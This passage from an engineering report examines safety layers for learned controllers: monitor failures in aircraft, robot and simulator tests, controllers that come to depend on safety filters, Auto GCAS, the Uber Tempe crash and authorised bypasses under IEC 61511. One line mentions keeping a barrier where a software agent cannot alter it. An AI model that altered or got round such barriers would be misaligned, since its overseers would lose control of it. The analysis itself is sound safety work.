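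A monitor can also work perfectly and check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor checked whether flight data were plausible, and its designers had assumed that a roll rate above 40 degrees a second must be an error. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

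An opposite mistake affected an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but its warning could reach the crew only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers restricted the warning to avoid false alarms, and would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

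Monitors can still be useful, but these cases show that proving a monitor correct isn't enough. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored conditions from the analysis of what could make the whole system unsafe, not from the detailed software requirements. If the controller and the monitor follow the same mistaken requirement, the monitor won't detect the mistake.

### When there is no safe state

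Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel result suits a system that can shut down safely, such as a reactor. A Simplex backup, however, only has to keep the machine in states where it can continue safely, so it doesn't have to stop the machine. For an aircraft, this could mean flying level with simpler software.

If an aircraft has only one engine, the recoverable region might be the places from which it could glide to a runway. Suppose it can glide 10 m forward for every metre of height it loses. At 1,000 m, it must stay within 10 km of a runway, less a margin for wind and turning. The monitor would have to reject a route that went further away, even while the engine was working, because it would be too late to intervene once the engine had failed.

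Just after take-off, the aircraft may be too low to glide back to any runway, and a rocket just after lift-off has even fewer options. A monitor then has no recoverable region in which to keep the vehicle. A safety layer might still reduce the risk, for example by blocking a command that would certainly cause a crash. But it would have to compare two dangers, as Jenny Howard did when she overrode the Shuttle's temperature sensors, and that requires much more information than checking a fixed limit. Designers can try to shorten this part of the flight, but the proofs do not cover it.

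## Simulation and robot tests of learned controllers with safety layers

The proofs for safety layers assume that the monitor's model matches the machine. Experiments can test this assumption and measure how often a layer intervenes and how much it reduces performance. Most experiments so far use small robots or simulators. In several, researchers deliberately used a faulty controller to make sure the layer would have to intervene.

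### Two hardware demonstrations

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex on a pendulum and a small rover. The pendulum was a rod hinged to the end of a horizontal arm, and a small neural network balanced the rod upright by controlling the motor that swung the arm. The monitor calculated an instability index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. It switched to the backup controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. After a hard push, the pendulum drifted towards a fall under the network's control, and the backup controller recovered it.

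The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, not the state that the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues knew that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, but they left this out to save computing time and because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They say the omission never caused a problem in their tests. The network's slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds in a 4-millisecond control cycle, so a larger network might have triggered the backup by being late.

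The rover drove along a 20-metre corridor with two turns, controlled by a neural network that read distances from a laser scanner. As walls or obstacles came closer, the safety layer limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person let it continue. The network never commanded more than 1 m/s, so the layer did nothing in a normal run. To test the layer, the team drove the rover at a wall at about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the layer triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyber-attack, the rover wove from side to side and the layer slowed it several times, but it reached the end of the corridor.

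These demonstrations show that the mechanism can work on real hardware, but not how reliably. Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and don't count collisions with and without the layer. They also kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small, because larger zones would have stopped the rover too often in a corridor two metres wide.

### How far ahead the monitor has to look

The safety layer for a wheeled delivery robot had to predict the robot's next state, but even that was not enough. Jäger and colleagues tested the layer first with the equations they had used to design it, then in a simulator with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and finally on a real robot. The robot had to stay within 1 m of a path. To create faults, they reversed the main controller's steering, which drove the robot away from the path until a backup took over.

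In the first stage, the monitor looked one control cycle ahead, or 0.05 seconds. The robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs, though it once came within 2 cm of the limit. In the more realistic simulator, the same look-ahead let the robot stray by up to 3.3 m. On the real robot, the worst deviation was over 11 m, because the robot did not move as the equations predicted.

A longer look-ahead made the safety layer switch to a backup sooner. The table shows the real robot's maximum deviation from circular paths when it used a slower backup, a faster one, or both.

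| Look-ahead | Slower backup only | Faster backup only | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The researchers found the right look-ahead by trial and error, so the original proof no longer explains why the robot is safe. The setting worked for one robot on the paths they tested, but a heavier load or wet pavement might require a different one. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model, which would be better than tuning the look-ahead but would complicate the model.

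The two backups were meant to complement each other. The slower one could recover from more states, and the faster one usually got the robot back to the path sooner. In the first stage, having both let the main controller drift 0.44 m on average before a backup took over, compared with 0.41 m or 0.39 m with only one. But on the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the pair broke the 1 m limit in 3 of 43 interventions, while the single backups never broke it in 86 interventions. The violations happened when the layer switched to the faster backup during a recovery, which can't happen with a single backup.

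Jäger and colleagues also studied chattering, in which a safety layer switches rapidly between the main controller and its backup near the edge of the recoverable region. Changing how far the robot had to recover before the main controller resumed made no consistent difference to how well the robot kept to the path. A poor model and a badly timed change of backup were far more harmful in these tests.

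Only three of the reported real-world runs used a learned controller, a neural network that imitated a human driver. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, a backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. This is encouraging, but no runs tested the network alone under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether the backup was needed. The circular-path tests on the real robot totaled only about 68 minutes of driving.

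### Needless stops

A safety layer can also do harm by stopping a machine when nothing is wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce such stops in a self-driving car. The team, which includes Lui Sha, had earlier built a layer that found obstacles with a laser scanner and a simple geometric method, and braked to a halt if the learned driving system missed one. But the layer didn't know where the lanes were, so it also stopped for obstacles beside the car's path.

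The new version gets lane positions from the learned system. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. To test it in a simulator, the team recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the commands did not account for the obstacle. They ran each test ten times.

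| Safety layer | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Older layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both layers prevented every collision, but the older one stopped the car in nine out of ten runs where the obstacle was not in the car's way. The new layer did much better, although the car still took about 44% longer than without a layer.

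The test could not measure how dangerous those stops were, because there was no other traffic to hit the car from behind and each run ended when the car stopped. Ten runs without a collision are also weak evidence of safety. The runs were nearly identical, and even ten independent runs would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

Designers normally keep learned information out of a safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues had to justify using it. They prove that the layer can use lane detection to help check obstacle detection if neither function feeds into the other. Under that condition, the car is as safe as before if only obstacle detection fails.

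It is less safe than before if both functions fail. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error makes the car drive unsafely by itself, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of unsafe driving when both functions fail is then

$$f_1 \ \text{(older layer)}, \qquad f_1 + f_2 f_3(1-f_1) \ \text{(new layer)}, \qquad f_1 + f_2(1-f_1) \ \text{(no layer)}$$

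With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 0.10, about 0.51 and 0.91. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because the older layer gave no guarantee in this case either. But two functions can fail together even if neither feeds into the other, and here the same learned model produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data. The risk of a joint failure may therefore be substantial, and the experiment could not reveal it because the team assumed that lane detection was always correct. They also assumed that the sensors worked and that obstacles stood still.

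In another simulator, the team reversed the flow of information, so that the layer reported the missed obstacle to the car's planning software and the car could steer round it. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, succeeding when the planner had started to change lanes before the layer needed to brake. This seems a promising way to avoid needless stops, but the team didn't run the older layer in the same simulator, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

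### Whether a controller comes to depend on its safety layer

A controller that learns by trial and error can damage things during training, so engineers may keep the safety layer on. But then the controller never crashes, and it may learn to rely on the layer instead of avoiding danger itself.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this happens by training 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some controllers trained without a safety layer and others with one of four types. Some of those with a layer lost points whenever it intervened. The team repeated each arrangement with ten random starting points, then tested every controller 100 times with the layer on and off. The table shows the success rates for one common training method, with a layer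 that switches to a backup.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, layer on | Success, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on the safety layer. Whether this happened was partly chance, because controllers trained the same way from different random starting points turned out differently. Engineers therefore need to test each finished controller with the layer off, at least in simulation.

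Training without a safety layer and penalising the controller for breaking safety rules was the most consistently good approach, but it is practical only where crashes are harmless. The ranking is also based on how well controllers worked with the layer off. For a spacecraft whose layer would always be on, the 2D docking controllers trained without a penalty look better, because they succeeded 92% of the time instead of 73%.

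Choosing such a controller would be risky, though, because safety would depend almost entirely on the layer. An operator who had watched the controller work well for months would not know how dangerous it was to bypass the layer. The Therac-20's interlocks hid a software fault in much the same way.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to move through a shared space while a barrier-function filter corrected their commands. When the researchers removed the filter, robots trained with one standard method collided in 98% of episodes.

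They give two reasons. The filter turns many different dangerous commands into the same safe one, so training rewards the dangerous commands for the safe one's good result. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so they never practise getting out of one.

To remedy this, they trained the controller on the corrected commands instead of the ones it had proposed. They also made up near-collision situations, calculated the filter's response to each, and trained the controller to copy it. Without the filter, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, which suggests a true rate below about 1 in 600 in those scenes. A rival method, which used penalties during training to prepare controllers to work without a filter, had collisions in up to 44% of episodes. But with the new method, controllers that had information about the whole scene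 still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. Robots with local sensing had no collisions in that setting, but about 5% to 7% of them did not reach their goals.

Gadipudi and colleagues had a practical reason to remove the filter. For 20 robots, the filter needed every robot's position and took 16.9 milliseconds to calculate a joint command, while each trained robot needed only 0.6 milliseconds to choose its own. Their method also worked on up to five small quadrotors flying together. But their limit on the collision probability assumes that the training situations cover those the robots will meet. Where a filter takes little computation, using this training and keeping the filter would be safer.

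Other recent work assumes that the filter will stay on after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train with the same filter they will use later, so they learn to do the task without triggering it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained with a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety rules. This result concerns performance with the filter on, so it is compatible with Hamilton and colleagues' findings.

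*FAITH* (2026) reports a safety rate of 21.53% without a filter in one comparison. Controllers trained with its finished filter in place achieved 99.98% and 100% in two test environments. When training did not account for the filter's corrections, controllers performed worse on the task because they had not adapted to them. The filter was itself learned, as was the one in *Turning Safety into Competence*, so neither paper is evidence for a safety layer simple enough to verify.

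Counting interventions can also identify a bad controller. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In one pendulum experiment with a fixed waiting time, the safety layer intervened on 80.6% of steps. The backup was controlling the pendulum most of the time, which nobody could have told from the pendulum's behaviour alone.

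### Robots controlled by large models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and produces movements for a robot. A simple safety layer is hard to design for such a robot because the robot has to touch some objects and avoid others. A layer that treated everything as an obstacle would stop the robot from picking up the bowl.

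Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, used more learned software to solve this problem. Their layer works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the most important obstacle, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds the carton in the image.
3. Depth measurements give its position and shape, and the layer fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it.
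4. A barrier function changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep its hand outside the ellipsoid.

In 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects near the target or in the robot's path, the safety layer reportedly improved collision avoidance by over 50% and task success by nearly 10%. Task success probably improved because knocking something over often ruins the task.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will not hit the obstacle, but only if the layer has identified and measured it correctly. The layer considers one obstacle at a time, and the proof covers the robot's hand but not the rest of its arm. The proof also assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the whole object. To remove errors, however, the software discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre, which could cut off a jug's handle.

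*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the safety constraints into the process that generates the robot's movements, instead of correcting each command afterwards. On the same set of tasks, this robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes and completed 81.62% of tasks, better than either the original model or a filter that corrected one command at a time. It still collided in about one episode in six, which would be far too often for a robot working near people.

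*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the robot model's attention, a record of which parts of the image most influence its output. This may reduce the computation the filter needs, but the filter and the controller can then fail for the same reason, for instance if the model fails to detect a glass. A fixed speed limit, like the rover's, would work without information about the task, but the robot could still knock the glass over slowly.

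## Automated vehicles and aircraft in service

Tests on laboratory robots can show that a safety layer works, but not how it holds up over years of ordinary use. The US Air Force has years of experience with its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. The experience with self-driving cars is shorter and harder to interpret. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its factory-fitted emergency braking was off. Engineers still disagree about whether a learned driving system needs a simpler one beside it.

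### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS guards against the mistakes of a human pilot rather than a learned controller. A fighter pilot may black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory (AFRL) that helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. The laboratory gives differing figures for aircraft losses. Weber puts the share at 26%, while AFRL says elsewhere that ground collisions cause about half of F-16 losses.

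An alarm can't help an unconscious pilot, so a ground collision avoidance system has to fly the aircraft itself. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to an open-source version, describes a monitor and an avoidance controller, much like the two parts of a Simplex system. The monitor keeps predicting the aircraft's path and looks up the height of the ground along it in an onboard database. The recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain, according to Thuloweit's 2016 Air Force news story, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground.

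A fighter needs only this one manoeuvre because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. Slower aircraft climb poorly but turn well, so their version can climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The monitor then has to calculate which of the three will clear the ground, as well as when to act.

Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* explains that the engineers avoided false alarms by having the system wait until a human would no longer have time to recover. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s, so it loses 100 m of height every second. If rolling upright takes one second, the aircraft loses 100 m during the roll and about another 140 m during the pull-up. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 240 m above flat ground, plus a margin. An alarm that gave the pilot three seconds to react would have to sound at 540 m. A pilot who meant to pull out at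 400 m would hear a false alarm on every dive, but the automatic system would not intervene.

The designers also ranked their aims, putting doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and avoiding the ground third. Avoiding the ground is the system's only purpose, but the FAA VAIL Project says that pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, and it then can't prevent crashes. Unnecessary recoveries could also distract or disorient a pilot.

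Because doing no harm comes first, the system switches itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is. A railway track circuit does the opposite, but switching off makes sense in flight, where a recovery based on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. The drawback is that the pilot may lose protection just when it is needed. If the pilot's instruments use the same sensors, one fault could both disorient the pilot and disable the system.

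Engineers put a lot of work into making the system tolerable. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project, after which engineers changed the predictions, the recoveries and the height margins to prevent more crashes and reduce nuisance activations. The earlier voting formulas suggest that doing both is difficult with a fixed set of sensors, but a more accurate prediction can improve both.

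Defence Blog reports that an F-16 pilot can override the system. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says that pilots insist on keeping final authority, and in the 737 MAX crashes the crews couldn't overrule an automatic protection in time. The F-16 override probably reduces safety only slightly, because a pilot who is unconscious or unaware of the danger won't use it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a learned controller, which could use an override just as easily when it was wrong.

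#### Aircraft and pilots saved

JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the latest count, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, which says the system is credited with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) dates the company's announcement to 2 December 2026. AFRL's count, undated and probably older, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

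Auto GCAS has saved about one aircraft a year. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* forecast savings of 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years, or more than two aircraft a year. But that forecast also included a system for preventing mid-air collisions, so the lower count does not show that Auto GCAS has underperformed. According to Air Combat Command, an analyst named Mapes forecast that each dollar spent would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. That analysis helped win approval for the system.

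Each Auto GCAS "save" is a judgement about what would have happened without it. On 5 May 2016, a trainee with the call sign Ocho passed out during a hard turn over the American Southwest. His instructor called "recover" several times over the radio. Ocho woke up, saw the ground coming fast and began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already started the recovery. He woke so late that he probably would have died without it, but nobody can be certain.

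The armed forces seem convinced of Auto GCAS's value. The Air Force's F-35s have had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two of its own aircraft types.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains why neither the car nor its operator braked in time.

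The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own system was driving. The companies gave two technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems.

These problems were real, but Uber solved both within nine months of the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority. The bypass had lasted because Uber responded to the conflict by removing the older protection, when it could have delayed testing.

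#### The one-second delay

Uber's system had its own emergency braking, but the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It therefore programmed the system to wait one second before braking if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² each second. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

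After the delay, the car braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

| Seconds before impact | The system's response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times |
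| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, while she walked steadily into the car's lane. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber had anticipated this in training its operators, who practised with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers.

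The car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the system predicted the collision. Even if it had braked without the delay, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, because Uber's limits at the time let the braking build up only slowly. Uber later allowed the braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The car's full braking power could have stopped it in about 21 m, but only if applied instantly. Most of the lost time came earlier, while the software was misclassifying the pedestrian.

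#### Would the factory braking have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the car would have missed her because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also at the limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking, which worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the speed by up to 28 mph. It was travelling at about 43 or 44 mph when the braking would have started. Still, when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

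Volvo's factory braking system would probably have prevented the pedestrian's death or at least made it less likely. It was far simpler than Uber's system, which had many more sensors and detected the pedestrian more than four seconds before the Volvo system would have braked. But the Volvo system did not have to drive the car, and in the simulation it would have braked slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency.

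The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. She streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed Uber for not guarding against such inattention, because people are very poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors seldom checked the videos from the operator-facing cameras.

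Uber had switched off Volvo's factory braking system, limited its own automatic braking, and relied on the operator as the main protection. It had a reason for each decision, but together they left one distracted person to prevent a predictable kind of accident. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber kept the Volvo system on, removed the delay in its own system, and put two people in each car.

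### Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz: two driving systems in one car

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a newer car, was designed with a simpler system alongside a learned one. Its Nvidia software includes an end-to-end driving system, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. This runs in parallel with what Nvidia calls a classical safety stack, which EVMagz describes as rules-based.

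NVIDIA says the learned system does the core driving, while the classical one adds redundancy and "safety guardrails". In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product.

How the two systems interact is also unclear. *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), RoboHorizon's news report on a demonstration, describes the car as choosing the safest and most comfortable of the two systems' paths. Sarah Tariq, who leads Nvidia's driving software, said it usually chooses the learned system's path. If this is accurate, the classical system may be more of a competing planner than a safety layer, which has to be able to reject a dangerous path even when the alternative is uncomfortable. The component that chooses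 between the paths also becomes critical, like the voter that compares three sensors.

RoboHorizon reports that the whole system runs on one chip, whereas Kani says the car's wider design includes redundant hardware. Both could be true if other components provide the backup, but a chip that runs both driving systems could still cause both to fail, as could any camera or object-detection software they share.

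The layer also needs protection from the controller. For software agents, the incidents of 2026 support keeping a barrier where the agent cannot alter it.

#### What outsiders have tested

Euro NCAP, an independent European crash-testing organisation, tested 49 models in 2025 and named the CLA its best performer. The overall score covers protection for adults, children and vulnerable road users, as well as driver-assistance features such as emergency braking and lane-keeping. The award is good evidence that the car protects people in standard tests, but not that the classical system would catch a mistake by the learned driver, because the categories don't measure that.

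Kani also cites two German testing organisations. TÜV SÜD certified Nvidia's process for managing cybersecurity, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronics. Such reviews can reveal bad engineering, but they don't measure how often the car would crash with and without the second system.

The company statements omit the most useful figures: how often the classical system overrules the learned one, how many of those interventions are necessary, and how many dangerous paths it lets through. Euro NCAP rated the complete car, so its rating doesn't show how much the two-system design contributed.

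The CLA also still relies on its human driver. NVIDIA's *Mercedes Benz* promises "Level 2++" driving. A Level 2 car needs constant supervision, according to the NTSB, but the driver may pay less attention the better the CLA drives. eeNews Europe reports that Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia plan to use the same pair of systems in an S-Class for future robotaxi services. Without a driver to take over, it would matter much more whether the classical system can overrule the learned one.

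### The case for fully learned driving

Nvidia also makes part of the case for dropping the second system. Kani writes that learned systems train on "exponentially more driving scenarios than any human could experience in a lifetime". If the learned path is also nearly always the better one, as Tariq's comment implies, a developer might reasonably ask why the car should carry a second, worse system.

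The most obvious objection to a hand-written layer is that it brakes when there is no danger. In simulated driving tests by Bansal and colleagues, the older safety layer stopped for an obstacle in the next lane nine times out of ten. Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. A developer might therefore worry about needless stops, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of these collisions followed unexpected braking, and human drivers get hit from behind too.

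A hand-written layer may also have less information than the model it overrules. Its designers have to decide in advance which objects and movements matter, and they can miss important ones. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, and it treated an unidentified object as stationary. A system trained on enough examples of people crossing between junctions might have slowed down without first labelling the pedestrian.

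But this is more an argument against putting such assumptions into the main driving system than against having a separate safety layer. Volvo's braking system had much less information than Uber's system but would probably have done better in Tempe. A safety layer doesn't have to understand the whole scene if it can reliably detect one serious danger.

The argument that a safety layer limits performance is harder to answer. Suppose a learned driver has one serious crash every million kilometres, and a safety layer prevents nine in ten of these crashes. Suppose the layer also brakes hard for no reason once every 10,000 km, and one in 500 of these stops causes a rear-end collision that does a quarter as much harm as a serious crash. The layer then prevents about 18 times as much harm as it causes.

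If the learned driver improves but the layer does not, this advantage shrinks. Once the driver has less than one serious crash every 18 million km, the layer does more harm than good. To remain useful, the layer would need to improve too, or intervene only in dangers so clear that false alarms are very rare, as Auto GCAS does.

It is hard to know when the learned driver has become that good. By the earlier rule for testing without failures, the developer would need about 54 million km of driving without a serious crash or any retraining to be 95% confident that it has. Developers could reasonably remove a layer after collecting such data, but a smooth demonstration or a few months of good driving is far too little evidence.

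Regulators' recent investigations have not settled whether simple safety layers help or hinder learned driving systems. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car under automated control hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January 2026, and NTSB is investigating the cause. Without knowing what the software detected and why it responded as it did, no one can tell whether a simple safety layer would have helped or got in the way.

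### What service records leave out

One crash isn't enough to estimate how often such crashes happen, and a count of successes is also limited evidence. Lockheed Martin's count of 12 saved aircraft doesn't show how many aircraft crashed with Auto GCAS switched on, or how often the system interrupted a pilot who was in no danger. To estimate its overall benefit, an analyst would need to know what happened to similar aircraft without it.

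The Air Force's total losses vary too much from year to year to show whether Auto GCAS prevents crashes. The Department of the Air Force's *USAF Aviation Class A Summary* (2026) shows between 5 and 24 destroyed aircraft a year from 2016 to May 2026. A system that saves about one aircraft a year would hardly show up against changes of this size. The totals also include accidents that Auto GCAS can't prevent.

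A count of crashes into the ground could be much stronger evidence than a list of saves. The FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 had no such crashes in the more than eight years after the Air Force installed the system. If the fleet would otherwise have had about one a year, the chance of eight years without any would be about 1 in 3,000. But the project doesn't provide the accident records behind its claim, and changes in training or flying hours could also have reduced the number of crashes.

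An analyst could also compare crashes per flying hour for F-16s with and without the system, but would have to allow for differences in the aircraft, their missions and their pilots. Thuloweit mentions older aircraft whose analogue flight computers needed new digital parts before they could run the system.

Self-driving cars need the same kind of comparison. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even 50,000 trips without a death would be compatible with a death rate as high as one per 17,000 trips (at 95% confidence). It also wouldn't show whether the cars were safer than human drivers on the same road at the same times of day. Companies also choose where and when to test, so a low crash rate may partly reflect easy routes and good weather.

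After the crash, Uber gradually shortened and then removed the braking delay, which was supposed to prevent unnecessary hard braking. It monitored for such braking throughout and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices, so the result doesn't show how often the car would have braked needlessly without the delay at 45 mph in Tempe.

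## What standards and law allow operators and require of learned controllers

A process plant may keep running with an interlock bypassed if somebody has worked out beforehand how to stay safe without it. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these plants, sets the conditions. Its main part dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. IEC's latest collected set, *Functional safety* (2026), still contains that edition.

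### An authorised bypass, step by step

Suppose the low-flow sensor on a running furnace starts giving erratic readings. According to Kenexis, an American safety consultancy, the plant can either shut down or keep running while technicians repair the sensor and something else performs its function. The steps for keeping the plant running combine clauses that Elliott quotes in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* with advice from Ed Marszal, who runs Kenexis and has long sat on the American committee for the standard. Both men work for companies that sell bypass-management software, so their advice calls for more caution than the clauses.

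1. A technician requests the bypass and states which device it covers, the reason and the expected duration.
2. Engineers analyse the hazard. The plant may keep running only if they find that substitute measures reduce the risk enough.
3. They arrange the substitute. Another working sensor is best. Otherwise a person watches a named reading, with written instructions on when to act and what to do.
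4. Authorised people approve the plan. Marszal suggests one each from instrumentation, operations and management.
5. The approval includes a maximum time.
6. An operator activates the bypass with a key or password, and the control room display shows that it is active.
7. Staff write it in the unit's logbook and discuss it at each shift handover, as AIChE recommends.
8. After the repair, technicians check the sensor, remove the bypass and close the record.

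The third step is the weakest when the substitute is a person. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic alarm and the operator who responds to it with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. In the earlier furnace example, bypassing a pair of sensors for a week meant the interlock would miss about one emergency in 50 over the year. A person who catches nine in ten emergencies during the bypass would improve this to about one in 460, but without any bypass the interlock would miss only one in 4,100. The one-in-460 figure also assumes that the person has time to act and isn't dealing with hundreds of other alarms.

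The time limit on a bypass should come from the reliability calculation. Engineers assume a repair time when they calculate the probability of failure on demand, and a longer bypass makes the result too optimistic. Kenexis explains that 72 hours is a common limit because it lets a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon wait for Monday's day shift. Choosing the limit for staffing convenience does no harm if the calculation includes it. If the repair isn't finished by the deadline, the plant should shut down or repeat the analysis, because nobody has assessed the extra time.

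IEC 61511 requires a plant to define the maximum time a bypass can stay active, but a note to the standard only suggests enforcing that limit automatically and limiting how many bypasses can be active at once. The Rotterdam operators, who preferred their untimed switches, would have been better protected if both suggestions had been requirements.

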